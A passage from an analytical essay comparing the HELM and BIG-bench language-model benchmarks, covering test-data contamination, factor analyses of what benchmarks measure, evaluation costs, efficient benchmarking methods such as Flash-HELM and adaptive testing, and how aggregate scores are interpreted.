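BART beat the best official score on all nine scenarios it had trained on. Its zero on OpenBookQA is a poor measure of what it knew, because guessing would get about a quarter of the questions right, so BART probably wasn't answering with a valid letter. The zero still confirms that BART had learned nothing it could use elsewhere.

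The experiment shows that HELM Lite's scores are easy to fake, but not that anyone on the leaderboard faked them. A real case would also be harder to spot, because a capable model that had seen half of the answers would do reasonably well on a held-back scenario, and its other scores would be excellent but not high enough to look suspicious.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looks for exposure to test questions in models that companies have released. The researchers gave four base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they answered. Some went on to write other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base even reproduced a typo from a programming test. The table gives the share of each test that a model reproduced, counting only complete matches of question,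 options or context, and answer.

| Test | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| HellaSwag | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 3.9% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The researchers then rescored the models with every recited question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, dropping it from first of the four models to last. The correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have answered some of those questions without having seen them. But a model may also have seen a question and not recite it, so a zero in the table doesn't prove that the model hadn't seen any of the test's questions.

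*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* proposes using private or regularly changing tests alongside the public ones, and developing better methods for detecting exposure to test data. Private tests are harder for outsiders to check, however. Outsiders found the faulty worked examples for BIG-Bench Hard because Suzgun's team had published them, and HELM's policy of publishing every prompt and answer allows the same kind of checking.

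### Are openly contributed tasks safer?

HELM's team took most of its core scenarios from datasets that had been public for years, whereas contributors to BIG-bench could write questions that no model had been trained on. That advantage was temporary, because the organisers then published the tasks online, where later models could be trained on them.

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that every BIG-bench task contains a canary string, which is a unique sequence of characters. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably trained on the tasks. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this method depends on developers knowing about the string and choosing to act on it. It can't stop a developer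 from training on the tasks to get a higher score.

The recitation figures are also inconclusive. All four models recited little of BIG-Bench Hard, perhaps partly because of its canary string. But none of them recited any of HellaSwag, an older dataset that HELM's experts selected, and DeepSeek's model recited more of BIG-Bench Hard than of OpenBookQA. Exposure seems to depend more on how each developer handles its training data than on who proposed the test. A doctor who wrote 40 questions about clinical notes would protect them best by keeping them off the internet, which she could do only if the benchmark accepted private tasks.

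## Coverage: how much of what matters each design tests

Even a test that no model has seen adds little if other tests already measure the same thing. Saying that one benchmark covers more than another can mean that it has more tasks, fills more of a stated classification, or measures more independent things. How HELM compares with BIG-bench depends on which of these is meant.

### Counting tasks and filling categories

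BIG-bench has 204 tasks and the first version of HELM had 42 scenarios, but these counts depend on how each benchmark divides its material. HELM treats MMLU as one scenario although it has 57 subjects, and RAFT as one although it contains 11 classification tasks.

Only HELM has a stated classification to fill, and the share it fills can look tiny or nearly complete:

| What would count as full coverage | What HELM covers | Share |
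|---|---|---|
| Every task that HELM's team listed under the ACL conference tracks | 5 of about 47 | 11% |
| Every quality on the team's list of possible metrics | 9 of 32 | 28% |
| Every combination of core scenario and metric | 98 of 112 | 88% |

Liang and colleagues give the last figure in their summary, but it measures coverage of scenarios and metrics they had already selected. The first figure understates coverage, since the 47 tasks include captioning images, which a text-only model can't do. Calculating such shares for BIG-bench requires borrowing or inventing a classification. HELM's list of tasks would be a poor choice because it has no obvious place for a chess puzzle or a film title written in emojis.

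### Two hundred tasks that measure one thing

A benchmark could have 200 tasks on 200 subjects and fill every category in a classification. But if the models rank in exactly the same order on every task, the full benchmark tells them apart no better than a single task would.

A group of tasks that rank models similarly to one another, but differently from the rest, is better evidence of a separate ability than disagreement between tasks alone. If each of the 200 tasks ranked the models at random, no task would predict any other, and the benchmark would seem to measure 200 independent things.

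Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding such groups. Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each task, and calculate how strongly each pair of tasks correlates. A correlation of 1 means that the scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they show no such pattern. The researchers then treat each score as a weighted sum of a few hidden quantities, called factors:

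score on task *i* = *L*ᵢ₁ × *f*₁ + *L*ᵢ₂ × *f*₂ + … + *e*ᵢ

Here *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the model's levels on the factors. The loadings *L* are weights that show how much each factor matters for the task, and *e*ᵢ is whatever is specific to that task, including chance.

Suppose two tasks depend on one factor, with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 and all quantities standardized. The factor accounts for 0.9² = 81% of the differences between models on one task and 0.8² = 64% on the other, and the tasks should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Software finds the loadings that best reproduce all the correlations in the table, but researchers still have to decide how many factors to keep and what to call them.

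Two common measures of fit are CFI, which should be at least 0.90, and RMSEA, an error measure that should be at most 0.10.

### Three factors in HELM's scores

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks. The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, and three factors accounted for 82% of the variation:

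- **Comprehension (33%):** mainly answering questions about a passage and summarising articles.
- **Language modelling (31%):** predicting the next piece of ordinary text.
- **Reasoning (17%):** mainly mathematics problems and abstract patterns.

The fit was poor, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26, which the researchers attributed to the small number of models. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that handles small samples better and found much the same groups. This agreement is reassuring about the method, but both analyses used the same 29 models, a few of which have a very large influence on the results.

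On the reasoning factor, two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score 3.11 and 3.58. The next model, from Anthropic, scores 1.04, and 23 of the 29 score below zero. The two OpenAI models alone account for about 78% of the variation in reasoning scores. HELM's original results for text-davinci-002 show a similar gap on four tests that load heavily on this factor:

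| Test | HELM's category | text-davinci-002 | Next-best text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Question answering | 62.0% | 36.2% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 89.5% | 48.4% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 35.0% | 16% at most |
| Synthetic reasoning in plain English | Reasoning | 65.1% | 29.4% |

These tests may depend on the same reasoning ability, or OpenAI's training may have helped with several different abilities at once. Two such models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

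Burnell and colleagues also found that models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning but lower on language modelling. These opposite differences suggest that HELM measures more than one ability, but the evidence is weak because one very small OpenAI model accounts for over half of the variation in language modelling scores.

They conclude from the three factors that a much shorter benchmark could measure the same abilities. They also conclude that HELM's tasks, though they look varied, test only three broad abilities, so measuring anything else may require new kinds of task, such as writing poetry or novels.

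The analysis used one performance score per task, so it leaves out most of what HELM's seven metrics might add. Robustness and fairness probably add little, because they rise and fall with accuracy. Calibration is more likely to add something. It correlated strongly with accuracy on both OpenBookQA and HellaSwag, but in opposite directions, so accuracy can predict calibration only if the benchmark is known. Toxicity had almost no correlation with the other metrics, but its scores barely varied.

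### General ability or model size?

Larger samples of models have produced stronger evidence for a single general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests from a public leaderboard, nine of them built from MMLU questions. They expected to find four abilities that psychologists distinguish in people: reasoning, subject knowledge, reading and mathematics. The four-factor statistical model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible.

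Ilić and Gignac then fitted a model with one general factor behind all 12 tests and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in studies of people. The model fitted much better than the one in the HELM study, with a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089. But they chose it after their first model had failed, and they allowed for extra links between three pairs of tests, so the good fit is weaker evidence than if they had specified the model in advance. They also acknowledge that their narrow range of tests may have made the general factor look stronger.

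Later studies still disagree about how many separate abilities benchmarks measure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) covers 60 models on 44 tasks and finds several stable skills, splitting broad abilities such as language understanding into narrower ones. The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement, since 44 varied tasks can reveal more separate skills than ten benchmarks can.

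Kearns suspects that a general factor may largely reflect model size. If researchers gave the same tests to children aged six to sixteen, nearly all the scores would correlate, because older children do better at almost everything. An analyst who didn't know the children's ages might call the resulting factor general intelligence. Similarly, larger language models usually do better on most tests, and models vary in size even more than children vary in age.

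He tested this on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. Model size explained about 47% of the variation between models on that factor.

His alternative, the structured capabilities model, makes two changes. It includes size as an influence on each ability:

ability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + remainder

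It also replaces the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The curve starts at the score that guessing would achieve and flattens as it approaches 100%. With both changes, the dominant factor disappeared:

| Kearns's model | Largest factor | Second-largest factor | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% | 16% | 0.088 |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41% | 37% | 0.062 |
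| S-shaped curve, with size | 41% | 36% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor seems to have come mainly from using a straight line, although Kearns concludes that it was an illusion produced by size. In the middle row, the analysis uses the curve and leaves out size, and the factor still disappears. Size probably belongs in the model, because two indices that balance fit against complexity favour including it, but it isn't what removed the dominant factor.

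Size doesn't explain all of the correlation between tasks either. The average correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64, and it was still 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size. Some of the remaining correlation could come from the amount of training data, which parameter counts don't measure. Many models on the leaderboard are also variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates, but Kearns removed only models with incomplete results.

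Nor would a link with size make an ability unreal. Older children really do read better, and age is part of the reason.

The factors in Kearns's final model may partly reflect difficulty instead of different skills. The largest factor, which includes counting objects and reading tables, improves in fairly small models, while the third, which includes tracking objects that people swap, improves mostly in the largest models. An easy and a hard test of the same skill could fall into different factors like these, because small models fail the hard test completely and large models all pass the easy one.

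### How far a few tasks predict the rest

Checking how well some scores predict others also measures redundancy, without naming any hidden abilities. Ye and colleagues did this with 56,143 results from BIG-bench. When they hid results at random, their program's predictions explained over 95% of the variation in the hidden scores and typically missed by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was a fairly easy test, since the data the program learned from often included the same model's score on the same task with a different number of examples in the prompt.

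A harder test hid every score on a group of tasks for some families of models, and the program still explained 86% of the variation. That figure reflects both redundancy among BIG-bench tasks and knowledge of which tasks are hard, because the program had other families' scores on the hidden tasks. If every model scores about 10% on one task and 90% on another, anyone can predict a new model's scores quite well without knowing whether the two tasks rank models alike. Larger models were also harder to predict, which is a reason not to drop tasks just because they were redundant for older, smaller ones.

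These studies don't settle which design measures more independent things. HELM's 27 tasks and the 19 from BIG-Bench Hard each produced about three sizeable factors, but the two studies used different models, and BIG-Bench Hard is a narrow selection from BIG-bench. The full collection probably measures more than that selection does, since Ye and colleagues found that varied sets of tasks predicted results on it better than BIG-Bench Hard did. A fair comparison would test the same few hundred models on both complete benchmarks.

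### Do the tests measure what their labels say?

Construct validity requires more than a large number of factors. Kearns describes two conditions from psychology, that tests of the same ability should agree with one another (convergent validity) and that they should agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). For example, two mathematics tests should rank models similarly, but if each agrees just as well with a history quiz, the scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

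HELM partly meets these conditions. Of the eight tasks it classifies as reasoning, five belong to the reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues' Bayesian analysis, two belong to comprehension, and one, a test of law school admission puzzles, belongs to no factor. The reasoning factor also includes BBQ, which HELM uses to study social bias, and CivilComments, its test of toxicity detection. Covering different uses therefore doesn't guarantee that the tests measure different abilities. This mismatch isn't necessarily a flaw, because HELM's team chose its core scenarios to represent uses of a model, not separate mental abilities.

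The results for BIG-Bench Hard are also mixed. Two tasks that involve looking up properties in a list, one about penguins and one about coloured objects, correlate at 0.93, as they should. But tasks on logical deduction and formal fallacies fall partly under the same factor as detecting sarcasm. The tasks of judging statements about sports and working out who is lying correlate at only 0.11. So an average over all these tasks is hard to interpret as a measure of "reasoning".

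Agreement between tests can also come from the way researchers run them. All of Kearns's tasks were multiple choice, and HELM used similar prompts throughout. A model that handles the format well will score higher on many tests, and factor analysis alone can't distinguish this effect from a broad ability.

### Tests that matter without adding a factor

Factor analysis measures how tests separate models, but people also use benchmarks to find out whether any model is good enough or safe enough. A test that is redundant for separating models can still be essential for finding that out.

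On TwitterAAE, HELM's test on tweets by African American and White users, even the best model predicted African American users' tweets much less accurately than White users' tweets. Liang and colleagues generally found such gaps in every model. Yet someone shortening HELM could reasonably drop TwitterAAE based on the Bayesian analysis, where its loading on language modelling is 0.94, almost the same as the 0.96 for The Pile, a large mixed collection of English text.

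A performance gap between two groups of users doesn't affect how models rank if the gap is the same for every model. Suppose three models score 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 bits per byte on White users' tweets, where lower is better, and 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 on African American users' tweets. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so the second set doesn't help anyone choose between the three models, but it is needed to decide whether any of them works well enough for African American users.

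None of the 27 tasks in Burnell and colleagues' analysis covers disinformation, but HELM's results suggest that part of it might not add a factor. The models that were best at writing headlines for a given claim included text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's model, which were also among the most accurate overall. Accuracy might therefore have predicted this danger fairly well in 2022, but only someone who had run the disinformation test would have known to read high accuracy as a warning. The link could also break if a developer trained a model to refuse such requests, because its disinformation score would fall while its accuracy stayed the same. Results were already more mixed when the task was to write messages urging people to act.

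BBQ shows how badly a factor can mislead. Burnell and colleagues' analysis groups accuracy on BBQ with reasoning, but the test is meant to detect prejudice. Its questions are about people from different social groups, and some deliberately leave out the information needed to answer. The three most accurate models were the only ones whose answers to those incomplete questions leaned towards common social prejudices.

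Averages also hide isolated failures. One of RAFT's sorting tasks is to decide which studies belong in a systematic review, a survey of all the research on a question. Several models scored 97.5%, but text-davinci-002, the most accurate model in HELM overall, scored 40.8%. A medical researcher who chose it for its general ability would not have expected such a low score on this task.

The chance that a test might catch an unknown failure isn't enough reason to keep it, since anyone can say that about any test. The case for keeping a test is strongest when people can name who a failure would harm and what score would be unacceptable. HELM's approach has an advantage here because its team could deliberately cover dialects and disinformation. BIG-bench also has tasks on social bias, but an open call gets such tests only if somebody thinks to submit them.

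### Scores and use outside the test

Burnell and colleagues point out that scores on tests of human ability help predict how people do at school and at work, which gives psychologists a further reason to trust those tests. The analyses of HELM and BIG-Bench Hard have no such outside check. Kearns tested his model by predicting scores on tasks he had held back, but those tasks also came from BIG-Bench Hard, and he describes them as contrived. *From Benchmarks to Skills* goes further by comparing its skills with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

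Even those votes measure something very different from performance in most jobs. To know whether a benchmark helps it choose a model to read patients' notes, a hospital would have to run several models on its own notes, have pharmacists count the drug reactions each one missed, and check whether the models with better benchmark scores missed fewer. Neither a classification of uses nor a large collection of tasks can replace that comparison.

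## Cost: computing, engineering and expert time

A hospital that tests models on its own notes has to pay for computing, engineers to set up the test and pharmacists to judge the answers. Public benchmarks need the same resources to build the tests, run models on them and keep everything working. HELM and BIG-bench assign this work to different people, so the design that is cheaper for one group can be more expensive for another.

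### Building the tests

Good test questions are expensive because they take expert time. BBQ, the test of social bias, took eight people six months, or about two person-years of work, according to Anthropic, where one of its main developers works. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates the cost of GDPval, an OpenAI test based on the work of 44 occupations. For each occupation, the estimate is:

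30 tasks × 5 reviews × 109/60 hours × average hourly wage

That makes about 12,000 hours, at a cost of $566,296. The researchers have low to medium confidence in this figure and think the true cost was probably higher. Their own machine-generated questions cost under $1,000, though they say GDPval may still be the better test.

HELM's team mainly reused existing datasets, so it didn't pay for most of the work of writing tests. It spent its time choosing datasets, writing software and making a few new tests. BIG-bench's contributors donated their tasks, so the organisers only had to review them, and no single budget included the cost of writing them.

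### HELM's bill for 2022

Running the benchmark is a separate cost, and Liang and colleagues published theirs. The first version of HELM, with 30 models, took:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Runs (one model on one scenario) | 4,939 |
| Queries sent to models | 17,431,479 |
| Tokens processed | 12,169,227,491 |
| Fees for commercial models | $38,001 |
| Computing for open models | About 19,500 GPU hours |

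A GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor. The evaluation averaged about 698 tokens per query and about 2.46 million tokens per run.

The fees depended heavily on each company's prices. OpenAI's davinci and its much smaller ada each processed over 420 million tokens, but davinci cost $8,440 and ada $169. The fees listed for individual models add up to $43,230, but the published total is $38,001. The two figures match if Cohere's $1,743, which is listed for each of its four models, is counted only once. Either the four models shared one bill or the published total is about $5,200 too low.

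Stanford didn't have to raise this money itself. Companies that sold access to their models gave the team enough credit to test them, and the owners of the three closed models covered the cost of testing those, which the total excludes. The open models ran on a network of computers shared by several institutions. The total also excludes the time of the paper's 50 authors, which may well have been the largest cost.

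This arrangement let a university run a very large benchmark, but it made the testers depend on the companies whose models they were testing. Limited credit affected at least one result. In the test for reproducing copyrighted text, the team took only one completion per prompt, although it would have preferred many to find each model's worst behaviour.

Testers without such support may not be able to afford this work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes a team that spent $5,000 testing GPT-4 on long texts. It argues that such costs have moved benchmarking towards private firms, which publish only some of what they learn. Testing AI agents can be expensive even for a single model. In *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over the software test SWE-bench Multimodal cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model.

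### How one question becomes many queries

HELM's metrics don't all add to the bill equally. Accuracy, calibration and bias can use the same answer from the model, and toxicity only requires sending that answer to Perspective. Robustness and fairness cost more because the model has to answer altered copies of the question. HELM also repeats its tests with three sets of solved examples. The number of queries is therefore roughly:

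questions × (1 + altered copies) × sets of examples

HELM uses up to 1,000 questions per scenario and runs each with three sets of examples. If the software also makes four altered copies of each question (one with typos and similar errors, and one each for dialect, gendered words and names), a model has to answer up to 1,000 × 5 × 3 = 15,000 queries per scenario. A test that measures only accuracy with one set of examples would need 1,000. Some multiple-choice tests multiply the total again because they attach each answer option to the question in a separate query.

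The queries are also long because HELM usually puts five solved examples before each question. If each example is about as long as the question, the examples make up about five-sixths of the prompt, and the model has to process them again for every question.

HELM tests robustness with mild edits to the input, chosen in advance. A more thorough test would search for the edits that most reduce a particular model's performance, using its earlier answers to decide what to try next, but Liang and colleagues judged that this would take too many queries.

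### Anthropic's experience with both suites

BIG-bench's design usually avoids these altered copies, but 204 tasks from hundreds of authors create a lot of engineering work. Anthropic needed "significant engineering effort" just to install BIG-bench on its systems. The suite then ran too slowly to finish all the tasks in a reasonable time, and speeding it up would have required rewriting it for the company's computers.

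Anthropic's engineers also found a bug in BBQ-lite, BIG-bench's variant of the BBQ bias test, and decided to implement BBQ themselves, which took one of the company's best engineers a full week. Running only the most important BIG-bench tasks would have taken less work, but BIG-Bench Hard did not exist yet, and to identify those tasks Anthropic would have had to run all 204 and analyse the results. Anthropic gave up on BIG-bench after this experiment.

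HELM needed no significant engineering from Anthropic, which only had to give the Stanford team access to its models. But results for a new model could take months, because HELM relied on volunteer engineers at a university and both sides were probably short of staff. By then, a company that changes its models often may no longer use the one that was tested.

Anthropic's account is good evidence of how much work the two suites took for one developer, but the difference doesn't come only from their designs, because Anthropic ran BIG-bench itself while Stanford ran HELM. If a central team had run BIG-bench, Anthropic would have avoided most of the installation work, and if Anthropic had installed HELM, it would have had some work to do there too. The bug in BBQ-lite is more closely connected to BIG-bench's use of open contributions, since checking the code for 204 tasks is a large job.

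Experts still need to interpret the results of central testing. When Anthropic ran its own version of BBQ, some models got a bias score of 0, which means no bias. The engineers were pleased until one of BBQ's developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether the models were answering the questions at all, and it turned out they weren't. Most users of a benchmark don't work with its developers.

### Fewer questions or fewer scenarios?

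Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied how to reduce the computation HELM needs without making it less reliable. A benchmark is reliable here to the extent that its results stay the same when arbitrary design choices change. For example, it doesn't reliably identify the best model if another reasonable set of questions would have produced a different winner.

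Their measure is called Decision Impact on Reliability, or DIoR. The researchers start with one design decision, such as the choice of 16 scenarios, and generate many random alternatives to it. They compare the original result with the result from each alternative, using a similarity score *f* between 0 and 1:

DIoR = lower end of the 95% confidence interval for *f*(original result, alternative result)

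For instance, if the similarity between the original ranking and the alternative rankings has a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.95, DIoR is 0.80. The lower end is a cautious choice because the similarity is unlikely to fall below it.

Perlitz and colleagues applied this to published HELM results for 37 models. For each decision, they created 1,000 alternatives by bootstrapping, or drawing at random from the existing items with repeats allowed. An alternative set of 16 scenarios might contain BoolQ twice and leave out IMDB. They checked whether the alternatives changed the full ranking, the order of the top two models, or each model's mean win rate. The mean win rate is the share of other models that a model beats on a scenario, averaged over scenarios. One flaw of this measure is that adding a weak model can change which of two stronger models leads.

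Results were unreliable across different choices of scenarios, and much more so with fewer scenarios. The full ranking and the win rates were highly reliable across different choices of questions. With a tenth of the questions per scenario, the ranking was nearly the same, and even with a 400th of them, models still fell into the same small groups. Neighbouring models, however, often swapped places even when the researchers used every question. A quarter of the computing was enough to keep models two places apart in the right order over 95% of the time.

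A simplified calculation shows why questions are easier to cut. Suppose a benchmark has *S* scenarios with *n* questions each. The expected error in a model's average score is roughly:

error = √(*a*² / *S* + *b*² / (*S* × *n*))

Here *a* is how much the model's true score varies between scenarios, and *b* is how much its results vary between questions. If *a* is 10 percentage points and *b* is 50, the errors are:

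| Scenarios | Questions in each | Total questions | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 10 | 160 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5.1 |

Adding questions reduces only the second part of the error, which is already tiny at 1,000 questions per scenario. In this example, 160 questions spread over 16 scenarios give a better estimate than 4,000 questions from four scenarios.

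HELM runs each question with all three sets of solved examples in the prompt, so 3,000 queries cover only 1,000 questions. Perlitz and colleagues found it better to use 3,000 different questions, each with one set chosen at random. This saved more than half of the computing with no loss of reliability.

### Are HELM's scenarios a random sample?

The result about scenarios relies on bootstrapping, which assumes that HELM's 16 scenarios are a random sample from a larger pool of equally good ones. Perlitz and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. If a benchmark covered every known ability, or followed a theory about which abilities matter, comparing it with randomly chosen sets of scenarios would be a poor test of its design.

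HELM required at least one scenario for each of its six tasks, so the selection wasn't random. A bootstrap sample leaves out IMDB, the only sentiment test, about 36% of the time, which that requirement would have ruled out. The bootstrap therefore probably exaggerates how arbitrary the selection was. But the choice of datasets within each task was more arbitrary, and nobody knows how much other datasets would have changed the ranking.

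The assumption fits BIG-bench better, because its tasks are the ones people happened to submit and the organisers accepted. A second open call would presumably have produced a different set. Random alternatives are therefore a fairly realistic picture of how a bottom-up collection might have turned out.

### How to shorten a large collection

Perlitz and colleagues call dropping datasets to save computing "ill-advised" and give BIG-bench Lite as an example. Their results suggest keeping all the tasks and using fewer questions from each. BIG-Bench Hard instead has 6,511 questions from only 23 tasks. Spreading that many questions evenly over all 204 BIG-bench tasks would allow about 32 per task and would probably give a better estimate of a model's average on the full collection. Ye and colleagues' results for varied sets of tasks also suggest this.

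However, asking fewer questions per task would have done little for Anthropic, which would still have had to install 204 tasks and find their bugs. Cutting tasks saves engineering as well as computing, which may be why people keep making short versions with fewer tasks even though cutting questions is statistically better. A central team can do the engineering once and then run every task on many models at little extra cost, so cutting questions suits HELM's way of working better than BIG-bench's.

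Small samples also make it harder to study particular failures. If a model gets half of a task's 32 questions right, its score on that task has a margin of error of about 17 points. That may be acceptable when scores are averaged over 204 tasks, but not for a hospital that cares about one of them.

### Flash-HELM: spending more on better models

Perlitz and colleagues used their findings to design Flash-HELM, which gives a new model a rough test and continues only if the model seems good enough for its exact rank to matter. They divide the ranking into five tiers: first place, places 2–4, 5–9, 10–19, and 20 or lower. Better tiers require more precise ranks. The procedure is:

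1. Test the model on a sample of 20 examples and calculate its rank.
2. Work out the best rank it could plausibly have, given the uncertainty for a sample of that size.
3. If even that rank is no better than the tier the sample was meant for, stop and report the calculated rank.
4. Otherwise, repeat with 50, 200 and 1,000 examples, and finally with all of them.

Suppose a model comes 30th on the first sample and the rank could be off by four places. At best it is 26th, which is still in the lowest tier, so testing stops. A model that comes 21st might really be 17th, so it moves on to the next sample.

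The researchers tried this on seven models that HELM had added after their analysis. The ranks matched those from the full benchmark to within the precision they had set, and computing fell by a factor of up to 200. It fell most for models that ranked low. Ranking a new leader still requires nearly the whole benchmark, so testing only the best models reduces computing much less.

HELM later added Flash-HELM to its software. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) object that weak models should also get accurate scores, especially in safety tests. That seems right, since a weak model that many people use can still do harm, and a rank given only as below 20th doesn't much help someone decide whether the model is safe.

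### Choosing questions by difficulty

Truong and colleagues, whose team includes HELM's lead author Percy Liang, take a different approach. A score on a small sample depends partly on whether the questions happen to be easy, so they estimate each question's difficulty and take it into account. They use the Rasch model, a standard tool from school testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *z*))

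Here *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is two units above the difficulty, the chance is 88%.

The formula also helps in choosing the next question, because a question provides information in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. That is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.105 when it is 88%, so one question at 50% provides more information than two at 88%. Adaptive testing software estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative remaining question.

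Measuring difficulty normally means having many models answer every question, which takes a lot of computing. The "amortized" part of the method avoids this by predicting a new question's difficulty from its text. A language model turns the text into 4,096 numbers, and a simple formula, fitted on questions of known difficulty, converts them into a prediction. These predictions worked about as well as difficulties measured in the usual way.

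The study used 22 datasets from five HELM leaderboards, with 183 models and 78,712 questions. To reach the same reliability as random selection, adaptive testing needed 50% fewer questions on average and up to 82% fewer on some datasets. On AIR-Bench, a safety test with 4,985 questions, 31 were enough.

Truong and colleagues obtained the savings of 50% and 82% with 200 simulated test takers, not real language models. If the simulated answers follow the Rasch model exactly, they suit the method better than real answers would. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, they also report a trial with a real model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they had left out when estimating question difficulty. Over the first 200 questions of the toxicity test CivilComments, adaptive selection gave much more accurate estimates of the model's ability than random selection did. This result is encouraging but covers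 only one model and one dataset.

Adaptive testing works best with a large supply of questions at every level of difficulty, so the team also trained a language model to write new questions at a requested difficulty. The generated questions came close to the requested difficulty, but this was measured with the same difficulty predictor that had guided the training. In a better check, real models answered generated AIR-Bench questions. For the eight models held back for testing, the abilities estimated from original and generated questions correlated at 0.81. The team still recommends that human experts review generated questions for bias, so the method still requires some expert time.

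Difficulty estimates would be especially useful when testers can't share their questions. Two hospitals with private patient notes could test different models and still put the results on one scale, whereas a difference in plain averages might only mean that one hospital had easier notes. But the method assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. text-davinci-002, for example, was excellent in general but failed at sorting studies for systematic reviews. A model like this breaks the assumption, and a short adaptive test could easily miss the failure.

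### Savings that depend on earlier spending

These methods need little computing partly because others have already run full evaluations. Truong and colleagues could estimate difficulty because HELM had published many models' answers to the same questions. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Testing Too Much?*, review 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and find that many of the methods depend on such earlier results. They also warn that when new models differ greatly from old ones, these methods may do little better than random sampling. Adaptive tests can't choose the next question until the model has answered the last one, so they can take longer even when they use less computing.

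According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the project as their time allows since 1 June 2026, and they will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. The existing difficulty estimates will therefore become less useful as models improve further beyond those HELM has tested, unless someone else pays for new full evaluations.

Even an unchanged benchmark needs upkeep. The policy warns that HELM's tests may break when outside services change or companies withdraw old models. One such service, Perspective, ends in December 2026. A central team can fix shared software once for all scenarios, but if the team runs out of time or money, this affects the whole benchmark. In a bottom-up collection, losing one contributor does less damage, but the person who best understands a broken task may have stopped contributing years ago.

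HELM's volunteers still accept new scenarios from outsiders, but only "notable" ones, meaning those that are widely used, have appeared in a peer-reviewed publication or matter to a particular community of users. The policy specifically excludes "homebrew" scenarios, so a doctor with 40 questions of her own would probably have to publish them or find other hospitals that want them first.

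## Interpretability: from a table of scores to a ranking

"Interpretability" here means what a reader can conclude from a benchmark's results, though in AI the word usually refers to understanding a model's inner workings. HELM's core table from 2022 has up to 98 numbers for each model, while BIG-bench's leaderboard has one.

### One average over 200 tasks

An average score doesn't show how a model's performance varies across tasks. A model that scores 60% on each of 200 tasks has the same average as one that scores 100% on 120 of them and zero on the other 80, though the two would suit different jobs.

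Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, criticise BIG-bench's leaderboard for combining tasks ranging from language understanding to causal reasoning into one score, which they find hard to interpret. A simple average also weights every task equally, so a task about sports counts as much as one about cause and effect. They say that decisions about how to combine scores have a huge influence on what people conclude about a system, yet researchers seldom explain them.

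The clearest example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It was wrong about 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. If the testers had used only light-skinned faces, the same system would have scored higher. An average score therefore depends on the mix of test examples as well as on the system. BIG-bench's mix came from whatever people submitted, so it's hard to say what its average score measures.

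This criticism applies to the leaderboard, not to the data behind it, since BIG-bench also has results for each task. But finding the relevant results takes much longer than in HELM's table, where a hospital that cares about calibration can look directly at the calibration column.

### What HELM gave up by refusing a single score

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models", the 2022 paper that introduced HELM, acknowledges that not giving each model a single score has a serious drawback. Readers could sort models by their SQuAD scores, but they can't do the same with HELM's table because one model is rarely better than another on every scenario and metric. To call one model better overall, a reader has to decide how much each of its wins matters. The paper also raises the concern that so many numbers would overwhelm people.

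The HELM team considered a table of scores more honest than a single ranking. A company that wants to run a model on phones should give more weight to efficiency than a company with its own data centre, so no single formula will suit both. The team left combining the scores to later work, though it accepted that crude summary numbers can be useful, as GDP and calorie counts are.

This position is sensible but hard to keep to when most people who visit a leaderboard want to know which model is best. HELM compromised by ranking models separately for each metric, using mean win rate.

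### How mean win rate works

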